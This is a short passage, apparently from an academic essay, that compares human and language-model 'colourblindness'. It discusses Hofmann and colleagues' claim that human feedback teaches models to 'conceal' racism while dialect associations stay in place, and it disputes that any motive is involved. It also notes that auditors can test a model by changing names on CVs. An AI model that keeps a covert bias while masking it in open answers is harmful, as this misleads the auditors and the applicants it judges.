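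The comparison between models and people is weaker for motives. In the experiments by Norton and colleagues, white participants avoided mentioning race partly because they worried about seeming biased. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback teaches models to "conceal" racism, but their results show only that the feedback changed answers to open questions about race and left the dialect associations in place. This can be explained without a concern for reputation. The word-pairing result is also not much like the experiment in which children failed to recognise discrimination, since the model may have taken an ambiguous word to mean a colour.

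Gotanda argued that a decision-maker must notice race before disregarding it, but a developer can weaken a model's representation of race before the model reaches a decision. It is also much easier to find out whether a name changed a model's decision than whether it changed a person's. An auditor can change the name on a CV and run the model again, but can't make an employer forget an applicant and decide again.
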